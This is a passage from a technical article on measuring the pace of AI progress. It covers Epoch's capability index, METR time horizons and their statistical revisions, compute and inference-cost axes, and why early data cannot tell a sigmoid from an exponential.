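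The dataset excludes models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, which leaves 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These scores cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The fitting program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values.

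A simple example shows how this connects models that share no benchmark. Suppose all slopes are 1.

1. An old model takes only an easy test and scores 50%, so its capability equals that test's difficulty.
2. A second model takes both the easy test and a hard one. It scores 88% on the easy test, which puts it 2 units above that test's difficulty, and 27% on the hard one, which puts it 1 unit below. The hard test is therefore 3 units more difficult than the easy one.
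3. A new model takes only the hard test and scores 73%, which places it 1 unit above that test's difficulty and 4 units above the old model.

Estimating the slopes as well requires more overlap, since a benchmark's slope shows up only when several models of different ability take it.

The scores don't determine the zero point or the size of the unit. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions, and neither does halving them all while doubling every slope. Ho and colleagues set the zero point and unit by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, whereas the published index fixes the values of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The choice is like that between Celsius and Fahrenheit and doesn't affect slope ratios.

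Epoch AI now fits the same formula with Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best one. The newer version accounts for scores varying less near 0% and 100%, and it includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90% after normalization. The method gives the two reference models no margin of error, so every other model's margin applies to its position relative to them.

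### Why the index rises in a straight line

Neither version uses release dates, yet Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose roughly linearly over time. The logistic curve is probably the reason. Suppose the best score on each benchmark follows a logistic curve in calendar time, σ(a(t − t₀)), where t₀ is the date the score passes 50% and a sets how fast it rises. The ECI formula then fits perfectly with capability equal to t, each benchmark's difficulty equal to its t₀ and its slope equal to its a. A straight line in capability is therefore equivalent to benchmark scores following logistic curves over time.

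Ho and colleagues chose the logistic partly because earlier work had found roughly this pattern, both over time and with growing compute. They did not use dates in the calculation, but knowledge of past trends helped determine its form. The same reasoning explains why capability comes out linear in the logarithm of training compute.

Still, the straight line was not guaranteed. If models had suddenly started improving twice as fast, scores on all the benchmarks in use at the time would have climbed faster, and the fitted capabilities would have bent upwards. Epoch AI has since reported such an acceleration. The estimated pace also depends on which data are included in the fit. When Ho and colleagues repeated the fit 100 times with randomly chosen sets of benchmarks, the median pace was 0.54 units a year, close to their main estimate of 0.55, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64.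 When they added the sparse data from before 2023, the estimate fell to 0.42.

Even a perfectly straight line would not show that progress is linear in any deeper sense. Write x = e^C for a model and d = e^D for a benchmark. The ECI formula becomes

s = x^α/(x^α + d^α)

which gives exactly the same predictions. If C rises in a straight line, x grows exponentially. No benchmark score could tell an analyst whether to call C or x "capability".

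The logistic curve also determines how much a gain in score counts. In log-odds, a rise from 80% to 90% is twice as large as a rise from 50% to 60%. Ho and colleagues also tried a clipped linear link function, a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which counts the two gains as equal. The two functions fitted about equally well, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.864 for the logistic and 0.868 for the clipped linear, and they predicted scores left out of the fit similarly well. The data therefore could not show whether the first gain is twice as large as the second or the same size.

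Distances on the index are hard to check against intuition. In the fit with the older data, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 1.0, although many people were more impressed by the earlier one. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later step feel smaller, or that the sparse early data made GPT-3's figure unreliable. Alternatively, the index's units may not correspond to what impresses people.

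A single number may not be enough to describe a model's abilities. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test of locating places from images. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) fitted four abilities instead of one and included human test-takers. It predicted scores left out of the fit much better than a single axis did. But only 6% of its table of scores was filled, and repeated runs settled on different axes until the researchers added two assumptions. One was that successive models in a family tend to improve with the time between releases. Because this assumption brings dates into the fit, trends along the four axes are weaker evidence about pace than a trend from a fit without dates.

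### How METR turns task lengths into a scale

METR avoids arbitrary units by measuring ability by the time people need to complete a task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure and then revise it. METR has 228 tasks, broadly in software engineering, each with instructions and a program that scores the result. Software engineers make timed attempts at each task, typically about four in total, and the geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurements and used an expert's estimate instead.

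Each AI then attempts the tasks several times on its own. METR then fits its time-horizon formula, which is a straight line in log-odds:

log-odds of success = a − β·log₂ t

Here a is the AI's ability and β is the drop in log-odds each time the task's length t doubles. The log-odds are 0 at the horizon, so log₂ t = a/β there. If a is 4.2 and β is 0.6, for example, the horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes. The same AI's horizon at 80% success, where the log-odds are 1.39, is 26 minutes. As with the ECI, release dates enter only when METR plots the results.

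This method is item response theory with difficulty measured by how long humans take on each task instead of estimated from the AIs' own results. Minutes have a true zero and a meaning outside the test, but the formula assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Going from one minute to two would have to add as much difficulty as going from eight hours to sixteen.

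Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption on 26 AIs by replacing the straight line with a flexible curve:

log-odds of success = a − β·f(log₂ t)

The function f is a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces, and it cannot decrease as tasks get longer. All the AIs share the same f, so it describes the tasks rather than any one model. METR had earlier tried splines, but they did not improve on the straight line, probably because each AI had its own spline.

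A second model also gives each task its own difficulty, which may be above or below the curve, and lets related tasks deviate from the curve together. It accounts for the fact that an AI tends to get the same result each time it repeats a task. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

The fitted curve was close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, which were all about equally hard for AIs. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

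To check the result, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the outcomes in each group from models fitted to the other four. They compared their models with a straight-line version that uses one β for all AIs and does better than METR's original method on all but one of their measures. They scored the predictions in four ways, two of which depend only on the horizons around 50% and 80%, and weighted the tasks in three ways. Both new models had better estimates than the straight-line version on all twelve combinations of score and weighting.

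Much of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their new estimates fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For most individual AIs, the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the evidence comes mainly from pooling them. For the most capable AIs, the straight line and the two curves nearly coincide.

A flat stretch in f can create a break in the trend. On the revised scale, the log horizon rises at the rate ability improves divided by the slope of f. Suppose, for illustration, that f were a quarter as steep between 2 and 30 minutes as elsewhere. If an AI series improved steadily, its log horizon would rise four times as fast as usual in that range, then return to its usual pace at 30 minutes. An analyst could mistake this for a breakthrough followed by stagnation, when both bends came from the choice of tasks.

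METR's published chart is largely free of this effect. Nguyen and Fithian linearly rescaled the abilities a from their second model and compared them with the logarithms of METR's horizons. The two matched almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and visibly more closely than METR's horizons matched the second model's horizons. Nguyen and Fithian explain that an AI's ability depends on its results on all the tasks, while the flat stretch affects only some of them. The straight line therefore gives nearly the right ability but converts it into minutes incorrectly.

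METR's chart may therefore measure ability in the Rasch model's sense rather than a true time horizon. If so, its slope is a more trustworthy record of pace, but its values between 2 and 30 minutes are harder to take literally. The question of units also returns, because the distances between abilities again depend on the logistic curve.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth in METR's data. They assume, among other things, that the tasks represent real work and that one number each is enough to describe ability and difficulty. Their longest tasks take about 30 hours, and they warn that the curve could turn flat or steep for longer ones, and that a straight-line fit wouldn't show it.

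### The case against any vertical scale

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) makes the broadest objection. It starts from the premise that claims about pace, such as "AI is speeding up" or "AI is hitting a wall", are claims about distances and so require an interval scale.

A benchmark score reflects capability only if it reflects what the test measures, and what the test measures reflects what people care about. Even if both relationships are loose, scores can still rank people or models. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4. But both relationships would have to be almost exact for the scores to show how much better. The choice of questions alone can prevent this. On a test of 300 problems, a model that learns one skill that lets it solve 60 more similar problems gains 20 percentage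 points, whether or not the skill matters much outside the test.

Lewis argues that statistical models have the same problem, because their distances come from assumptions. The ECI assumes that score rises with capability along the same curve on every benchmark, apart from a shift and a stretch. There is no obvious reason for a chess puzzle set and a science exam to share a curve. If each benchmark can have its own, any relabelling that keeps the capabilities in the same order fits the scores equally well, as in Mokken scaling, a looser form of item response theory. Lewis concludes that current measures can rank models but cannot establish how fast they improve.

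Time horizons have a related problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 have horizons of 293 and 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to minutes, the step from one version to the next would be larger than all earlier AI progress. Lewis suggests that the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty relative to their own ability. An exponential rise in horizons would then reflect a roughly linear rise in capability. Lewis cites research finding that human completion times vary roughly on a logarithmic scale, and METR's finding that its own engineers were about ten times as fast as the recruited ones on the same tasks.

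The first premise is too strong. Claims about gradual acceleration need an interval scale, but a sharp change in slope keeps the same ratio under any smooth relabelling of the scale. Suppose the horizon is 60 minutes when its doubling time falls from eight months to four. Its growth rises from about 5 minutes a month to about 10, or on a log scale from an eighth of a doubling a month to a quarter. The ratio is 2 on both scales. Faster human test-takers would not change the ratio either if they cut every task's length by the same factor, because the curve on a logarithmic chart would move down without changing slope.

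Lewis has a separate argument that does cast doubt on sharp breaks. METR's suite combines several sets of tasks. Roughly the shortest 25% are small single steps from SWAA, and most of the rest are longer tasks from HCAST. The share of tasks completed starts rising faster at about 25%, where SWAA gives way to HCAST. If the same difference in ability produces a larger difference in scores on HCAST than on SWAA, steady progress would look slow on the short tasks and fast on the long ones. There is reason to expect this, because a long task is a chain of steps and all-or-nothing scoring magnifies small differences in accuracy per step.

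The ECI may have a similar join between older and newer benchmarks. In Lewis's analysis, benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones, or about twice as steep when the fit has no penalty. Many of the newer benchmarks test multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are trained to do. The same artifact could then affect both the ECI and the time horizon, in which case a 2024 speed-up in one would not independently confirm a speed-up in the other.

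Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. Newer benchmarks may really separate models more sharply, in which case the ECI's slopes correctly account for the difference. Or older benchmarks may have shallow slopes only because most of the models tested on them score near the ceiling. Nguyen and Fithian's study doesn't resolve this for METR's tasks, because it gives every task the same β. A direct test would be to estimate separate slopes for SWAA and HCAST and check whether the bend remains.

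METR's original method seems to handle short tasks badly. Lewis reports that Opus 4.6's horizon falls by about 25% if the data are changed so that it passes every short task it failed. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. Using one slope β for all AIs, as Nguyen and Fithian's baseline does, should largely remove this problem, because with the slope fixed, an extra success can only raise an AI's estimated ability.

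### Refitting with other curves

How much the logistic assumption matters depends on whether all the benchmarks share the same curve. Replacing the logistic with another S-curve on every benchmark should change the broad trend little. Each benchmark covers only part of the range, and the new curve stretches some distances and shrinks others within that part. Much the same happens on the next benchmark, and these errors mostly cancel over a range that spans many benchmarks.

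Lewis accepts that this choice is relatively minor. ECI values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so discarding the distances between scores leaves a similar picture. Rank would still be a poor measure of pace, because a lab that split one large advance into 100 small releases would appear to speed up.

Allowing a different curve for each benchmark is more serious. If harder benchmarks had progressively more distorted curves, the errors would add up and could bend a straight trend in either direction. Researchers can check a curve's shape if they have enough results. Chess ratings, for example, switched from a normal to a logistic curve because weaker players beat stronger ones more often than the normal curve predicted. Such differences show up mainly at very high and very low scores, where AI benchmark results are sparse and noisy.

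Refitting the ECI with several link functions would still be a useful test, as would fitting each model only on benchmarks older than itself. If the speed-up disappeared under another reasonable link function, that would be strong evidence that the scale had produced it, but if it remained, a gradual drift in the benchmarks could still be responsible.

Simulations could narrow that gap by showing how much the curves would have to differ between benchmarks to make a steady trend look like the observed one. If small differences were enough, the index could not support claims about pace. If the differences had to be far larger than those visible in real scores, the scale would be unlikely to explain the speed-up.

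## Plotting against calendar time or against compute

The horizontal axis can also create or hide a break, even when the vertical scale is sound. Suppose each tripling of training compute adds 10 points of capability. The table shows two imaginary AI industries. In the first, developers triple compute each year until year 3 and then multiply it by nine each year. In the second, they triple it every year except the fourth, when compute stays constant but a new method adds 10 points at every level of compute.

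| Year | Compute, spending surge | Capability | Compute, new method | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 3 | 110 | 3 | 110 |
| 2 | 9 | 120 | 9 | 120 |
| 3 | 27 | 130 | 27 | 130 |
| 4 | 243 | 150 | 27 | 140 |
| 5 | 2,187 | 170 | 81 | 150 |
| 6 | 19,683 | 190 | 243 | 160 |

With the spending surge, capability growth doubles from 10 points a year to 20, because the logarithm of 9 is twice the logarithm of 3. All seven points lie on one straight line when plotted against log compute. With the new method, capability rises by a steady 10 points a year, so a plot against time shows no break. Against log compute, the points fall on two parallel lines with a vertical step between them.

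If capability depended only on the logarithm of compute spending, doubling its slope against calendar time would require squaring the yearly growth factor of spending, a very large change. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. These figures cover more than training, but under the same assumption, Anthropic's capability would rise just 26% faster than OpenAI's.

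A slowdown in compute growth would bend the calendar trend downward. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker derive that the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that of compute, so halving compute growth halves horizon growth. As a check, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, inferring most of the horizons from benchmark scores. Once each combination of family and benchmark had its own starting level, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation, although the lines flattened somewhat at the top. They then applied their model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, and projected a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. Someone looking at a calendar chart could easily mistake that delay for a lack of new ideas.

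### When a new method moves the curve

Reasoning models are the best-documented case of a new method that shifts the whole compute curve. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* measures the shift in three steps:

1. Fit a sigmoid to the scores of ordinary GPT models against their pretraining compute.
2. Read off how much compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model's score.
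3. Divide that by the compute of the model from which the reasoning model was probably built.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, o1 performed like a version of GPT-4o with about nine times the pretraining compute, though its actual training compute was probably less than 20% higher than GPT-4o's. If training compute grows by a factor of four and a half a year, as the estimates of Ho and colleagues imply, a ninefold gain equals about a year and a half of scaling, so developers could have stopped scaling for that long without a dip in the calendar trend.

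The ninefold figure is rough. A similar comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a gain of between 1 and 100 times, with a central estimate near 10. That comparison assumes that the newer model is the older one plus reasoning training. About half of the gain came from letting the model think for longer, which increased its output 10 to 20 times. Part of the step on a plot against training compute therefore comes from extra inference compute, which that axis does not include.

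On a plot against training compute, a new frontier model sometimes sits to the left of an older one. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training (the training that follows a model's main run) with a smaller model. Yet GPT-5 is about a year's progress ahead of GPT-4.5 on Ho and colleagues' capability scale.

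A compute axis can produce artifacts of its own when methods improve steadily. In the earlier notation, capability rises along the frontier by g_x·x′(t) + g_t a year. Dividing by x′(t), the yearly growth of log compute, gives the slope against log compute:

g_x + g_t/x′(t)

If compute grows faster, this slope falls, because there is less time for methods to improve between one compute level and the next. The next table uses the central estimates of Ho and colleagues, with methods adding 0.30 units a year throughout.

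| Yearly growth of compute | Capability units per year | Units per tenfold rise in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1× | 0.43 | 1.3 |
| 4.4× | 0.55 | 0.9 |
| 20× | 0.80 | 0.6 |

A surge in compute looks like an acceleration when scores are plotted against calendar time and like diminishing returns when they are plotted against compute, although neither the pace of research nor the returns to compute has changed. With methods held fixed, a tenfold rise in compute would add only about 0.4 units in every row. An analyst can recover that figure only by comparing models trained with the same recipe or by estimating the effects of compute and time together.

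### How stable the compute curves are

Owen found in 2024 that benchmark scores tend to follow S-curves against compute. Citing his work, Ho and colleagues warn that forecasts are especially hard before a benchmark reaches the steep part of its curve.

The largest recent test is *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026). It estimates the score a developer can expect from a given amount of pretraining compute, using the post-training methods available at the time. The data include about 5,000 existing results, mainly from the Open LLM Leaderboard (a public ranking of models anyone can download), and results from about 2,400 models that the team tested itself. The main analysis covers six benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), BBH (varied reasoning puzzles), the hardest level of the MATH competition problems, GPQA, MuSR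 (multi-step reasoning) and MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to MMLU).

For each benchmark they fit an upper boundary,

q(z) = y₀ + L·σ(a + βz)

where z is the base-10 logarithm of pretraining compute, y₀ is the floor, and y₀ + L is the ceiling. The boundary is meant to lie above 98% of models at each level of compute. To get this, the fit penalizes a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it. Zhang and colleagues avoid using the single best score because it tends to rise as more people submit models, and because it is vulnerable to freak results. One small model, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BBH, while the next best model built on the same base scored 36%.

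Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the others covering the three quarters to March 2025. They fitted the sigmoid boundary in one period and checked it in the next, using only levels of compute that both periods covered. The share of new models below the boundary missed the 98% target by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. A more flexible curve did slightly worse than the sigmoid, at 2.4.

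On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the error stayed within two points in every test. The boundary rose on MATH, most clearly between the first two periods, and rose less on IFEval. Post-training adds most to a base model's score on these same two benchmarks. At 10²⁴ operations, the boundary for all periods combined is 83% on IFEval, 54% on MATH and 42% on GPQA.

The stability on the other four benchmarks is weaker evidence than it appears. Successive periods are only about three months apart, so even a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency would shift the curve by only a factor of 1.8 in compute. Many entries in different periods also share a base model, whose pretraining could not improve between periods. More than 600 entries use Llama 3 8B. Finally, a boundary that is too high can miss the target by at most two percentage points, because at most 100% of models can lie below it.

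The models that Zhang and colleagues evaluated themselves are a harder test of the old boundaries, because they include models from as late as March 2026 and new families such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Nearly all of them still scored below the old boundaries. The main exceptions were again on MATH, where the boundary rose mostly at high compute.

Model size is a less stable axis than compute. For models with 13 billion parameters, the attainable MATH score rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest dates in the data, and the MMLU-Pro score rose from 15% to 52%. Part of the MMLU-Pro gain may come from training models of the same size on more data, which uses more compute.

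Leaked questions could also push a boundary up. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by comparing models' log-odds on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, with their log-odds on an older set of MATH problems. Models released after the competition did slightly better on it than their MATH scores predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15, with 90 models).

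Among frontier models, GPQA scores rise clearly with pretraining compute, but scores on MATH and a mock AIME do not. Reasoning training is a plausible explanation, since it especially improved mathematics while adding little to pretraining compute. A plot of frontier models' mathematics scores against pretraining compute no longer tracks the main source of improvement.

### What training compute leaves out

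Software efficiency improves when better algorithms or data reduce the training compute needed to reach a given capability. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho estimates that this requirement falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and 50-fold. After two years within that range, a training run could achieve what would previously have taken 4 to 2,500 times as much compute.

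Published estimates are even further apart, with error bars ranging from 1.1 to 300 times a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its high figure on the models that reached each capability level with the least compute so far. Ho attributes the spread mainly to missing data, because few models have both a compute estimate and scores on a long-lived benchmark. Statistical assumptions also affect the estimates. One of Ho's papers assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given date, and a critic calculated that this could have inflated the growth rate as much as ninefold.

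No single yearly factor can fully correct the axis, because some improvements raise efficiency more at larger scales. In experiments that Ho cites, the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, also makes compute harder to compare. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher.

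Researchers often multiply training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute". This helps with forecasts but can make a test for breaks circular. If an analyst infers each model's efficiency from its capability, every model will lie on the expected curve, even one built with a radically new method. The efficiency estimate has to come from other evidence, such as experiments that train models with and without the method.

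Pretraining compute also excludes the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord estimates that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute, an increase that was feasible only because developers had started from a very low level.

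Most developers do not publish the figures analysts would need to add up these components. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much AI companies disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with major gaps on compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* lists training compute among four subjects on which the whole industry is opaque. Outsiders therefore have to estimate the totals, and random errors in those estimates make the fitted slope too shallow. The gaps are largest for the closed models that set most records, so a compute chart may have the fewest reliable points where a new method would first appear.

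### Inference costs and logarithmic axes

Developers usually plot scores against inference compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis. Ord warned in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that readers misinterpret these charts. A straight line on one means that steady gains require exponentially rising costs. Suppose a model scores 20% at $1 per task and gains 20 points with each tenfold increase in spending. Going from 20% to 40% costs an extra $9 per task, while going from 60% to 80% costs an extra $900.

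Even simply retrying a problem can produce such a line. If a model solves a problem on 1% of its attempts and a program can check the answers, 10 attempts give it about a 10% chance of success and 100 attempts give it 63%. Ord points to experiments that ran models up to thousands of times per problem. Between about 20% and 80%, scores rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, without any change to the model. On a chart of scores against release dates, giving the latest model more compute would look like a jump in capability.

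The ARC-AGI results for o1 and o3 show how much the choice of axis can matter. OpenAI's o1 scored up to 32% on these puzzles, and a few months later o3 scored between 76% and 88%. But the lower-compute o3 setting used over 10 times as much inference compute as the lowest-compute o1 setting, and the higher-compute one used over 1,000 times as much. Nobody had published results for the two models using the same amount of compute. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for this benchmark, which probably raised its score further.

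Comparing models at equal cost can shrink an apparent jump in scores. Suppose an old model scores 30% at $1 per task and gains 15 points with each tenfold increase in spending, while a new one scores 85% at $1,000. The reported scores differ by 55 points, but the old model would score 75% at $1,000, so the gap at equal cost is only 10 points. If the old model instead levels off at 50%, the gap is 35 points, and more spending on the old model would not close it. Ord therefore treats a higher plateau or a steeper slope as better evidence of progress than a curve that has only moved to lower costs. From the published ARC-AGI points, Ord thought o3 was probably better than o1 at equal cost, but could not tell by how much.

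Ord also converted the extra cost into time. If better software cuts costs threefold a year and cheaper hardware cuts them by another factor of 1.4, a thousandfold reduction takes about five years. At constant cost, the move from 32% to 88% would then represent five years of progress rather than three months. Ord (2025) later reported that the estimated cost of the cheaper o3 setting had risen from $20 to $200 per task, which suggests that the expensive setting cost about $30,000 rather than $3,000.

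But inference prices have fallen faster than Ord assumed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score dropped five- to tenfold a year for frontier models. At those rates, a thousandfold reduction takes three to four years, and a ten-thousandfold one four to six. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* cautions that benchmarks may exaggerate the fall in costs, because small distilled models do disproportionately well on them.

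Time horizons raise a similar question, since METR gives each model enough compute for its performance to level off. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, divided the cost of reaching a horizon by its length to get an hourly rate. For o3, the rate was $40 at its lowest and $350 at the model's full horizon of an hour and a half, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly rates, which Ord considers moderate evidence that rising inference spending drives part of METR's trend. The comparison covers few models, and the prices for o3 and GPT-5 were estimates based on the more expensive o1.

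The hourly rate is probably too high because it divides the budget by the model's horizon. The budget also has to cover much longer tasks, since successes on those tasks partly determine the horizon. A better comparison caps spending on each task at a fixed fraction of what a human would cost, so the budget grows with the task. In METR's public data since 2024, the horizon doubles about every three months without a cap, and almost as fast when the cap is one thirty-second of the human cost.

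## Why early data cannot tell a sigmoid from an exponential

A percentage score has to level off by 100%, so an analyst knows roughly where its S-curve ends. Time horizons have no such limit, so anyone who fits a logistic curve to METR's horizons must estimate the ceiling from the trend, and early data contain very little information about it. An analyst can therefore easily announce a plateau while growth is still exponential.

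### How late the ceiling shows

Let the horizon h follow a logistic curve with ceiling K:

h(t) = K·σ(r(t − t₀))

Here r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the inflection point, the date when the horizon is gaining the most minutes per month and stands at half of K. Long before t₀, the curve is almost identical to the exponential K·e^(r(t − t₀)). Dividing the exponential by the logistic gives

1 + e^(r(t − t₀)) = 1/(1 − h/K)

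so the gap between them depends only on how much of the ceiling the horizon has reached. The logistic's own growth rate is r(1 − h/K).

| Share of ceiling reached | Exponential is higher by | Growth rate as a share of r |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 99% |
| 10% | 11% | 90% |
| 25% | 33% | 75% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 75% | 300% | 25% |

In a January note, METR (2026) puts the typical error on one model's horizon at about a factor of two in each direction. A single measurement with that much error can't separate the two curves until the horizon is about halfway to its ceiling. Combining several measurements helps, and comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because the models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. But the early growth rate is also uncertain, and a slightly slower exponential would lie closer to the sigmoid.

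A small example shows how unstable the estimated ceiling is. Three measurements at equal intervals, y₁, y₂ and y₃, determine a logistic curve exactly, and its ceiling is

K = [y₂²(y₁ + y₃) − 2y₁y₂y₃]/(y₂² − y₁y₃)

The denominator is zero for an exact exponential, so when the data are nearly exponential, a tiny error in one measurement changes the estimate of K enormously. Suppose the true horizons are 40, 80 and 160 minutes, and METR measures the first two without error.

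| Third measurement (minutes) | Error | Fitted ceiling | Horizon at inflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | none | none | none |
| 152 | 5% low | 800 | 400 |
| 144 | 10% low | 400 | 200 |
| 128 | 20% low | 200 | 100 |

A 20% error in one model's horizon can change the fitted curve from an exponential to a logistic with a ceiling of 200 minutes and an inflection that has already passed. If the third measurement is too high, the data grow faster than an exponential and no logistic fits. The same errors affect the estimated ceiling much less later in the curve. Horizons of 100, 150 and 180 minutes imply a ceiling of 200 minutes, and a 10% error in the last one changes that estimate to 164 minutes if it is too low or 283 if it is too high.

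Epidemiologists face the same problem during an outbreak. *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast* (Castro, Ares, Cuesta and Manrubia, 2020) fitted a model of infection and lockdown to Spain's COVID-19 cases. Even when new infections were slowing, the model could not predict when the peak would come or whether the lockdown was strict enough to end the outbreak. Its forecasts were reliable for a short time, then the possible paths diverged very quickly. The same thing happened with error-free simulated cases, so better data would not have solved the problem.

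METR gives much the same reason for not fitting a logistic to its time horizons. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that growth shows no sign of slowing, and that small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings when only the left side of the curve is fitted. This is a good reason to distrust a fitted plateau, but a plateau could still be near, because a logistic's proportional growth rate has fallen by only a tenth when the curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling.

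### The Wharton sigmoid

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania disputed that this growth was exponential. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's own horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025), and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025. METR had also considered a sigmoid in its paper, but placed the inflection far in the future.

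Ge and colleagues compared the curves by mean squared error, the average squared distance between the fitted and measured horizons. Their sigmoid had an error of 27 and METR's exponential an error of 340, equivalent to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. The gap depends heavily on the loss function, the measure of error that a fit minimizes. METR fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, while Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid to the horizons in minutes.

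A curve fitted to horizons in raw minutes depends almost entirely on the last few models. It gives almost no weight to the years in which horizons grew from seconds to minutes, which provide most of the evidence for an exponential. For example, a curve might be 20% too high for a model with a 160-minute horizon and 100% too high for one with a 4-minute horizon, roughly that of GPT-4. In raw minutes, the squared errors are 1,024 and 16, so the recent model's error counts 64 times as much as the older model's. In natural logarithms, the squared errors are 0.03 and 0.48, so the older model's error counts about 14 times as much as the recent model's.

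The comparison also judges METR's line by a measure the line was not fitted to minimize. An average squared error of 340 over 15 models totals about 5,100, which a single miss of 71 minutes would produce. Logarithms suit these data better because the measurement errors are roughly proportional to the horizon. A loss in raw minutes treats a ten-minute error as equally likely for GPT-2, whose horizon is a few seconds at most, and for GPT-5, whose horizon is over two hours.

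Fitting to logarithms would not hide a real slowdown, because if the newest models had fallen below the exponential, they would also lie below the straight line on a logarithmic chart. The exponential had an R² of 0.98 on that scale, but Ge and colleagues rightly object that METR published no such figures for a sigmoid.

### Stacked sigmoids

Ge and colleagues also suggest why exponential growth might end. They argue that ordinary language models improved rapidly as developers added data and parameters, then began to level off as scaling became too expensive. Reasoning training arrived in late 2024 and kept overall capability rising, but they say it will level off too, and that only another breakthrough of similar size could sustain exponential growth.

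Their model multiplies the two components:

horizon = γ₁·b(d)·(1 + γ₂·r(d))

Here d is the release date, b is base capability, r is reasoning capability (zero for models without it), and γ₁ and γ₂ scale their contributions. They estimated it from the models' successes and failures on individual tasks, trying three shapes for b and r. With sigmoids, the base component reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning component on 6 June 2026. This forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens.

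In raw minutes, the sigmoid version has a mean squared error of 204, against 512 for flexible splines and 2,875 for exponentials. This ranking is weak evidence for sigmoids, although Ge and colleagues take it as support. When γ₂ is close to zero, the version with exponentials reduces to METR's single exponential, which has an error of 340. It should therefore fit at least as well as METR's model if both are fitted to minimize this error. Its error is about eight times as large because it was fitted to maximize the likelihood of the task results instead.

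The two sigmoid analyses also differ on timing. The single curve puts total capability past its inflection in June 2025, while in the two-component model reasoning keeps speeding up for another year. Both use the same 15 AI models, so the date of the plateau depends largely on the choice of equation.

To explain why a series of sigmoids can resemble an exponential, Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about k of them multiplied together, with inflection points a distance α apart:

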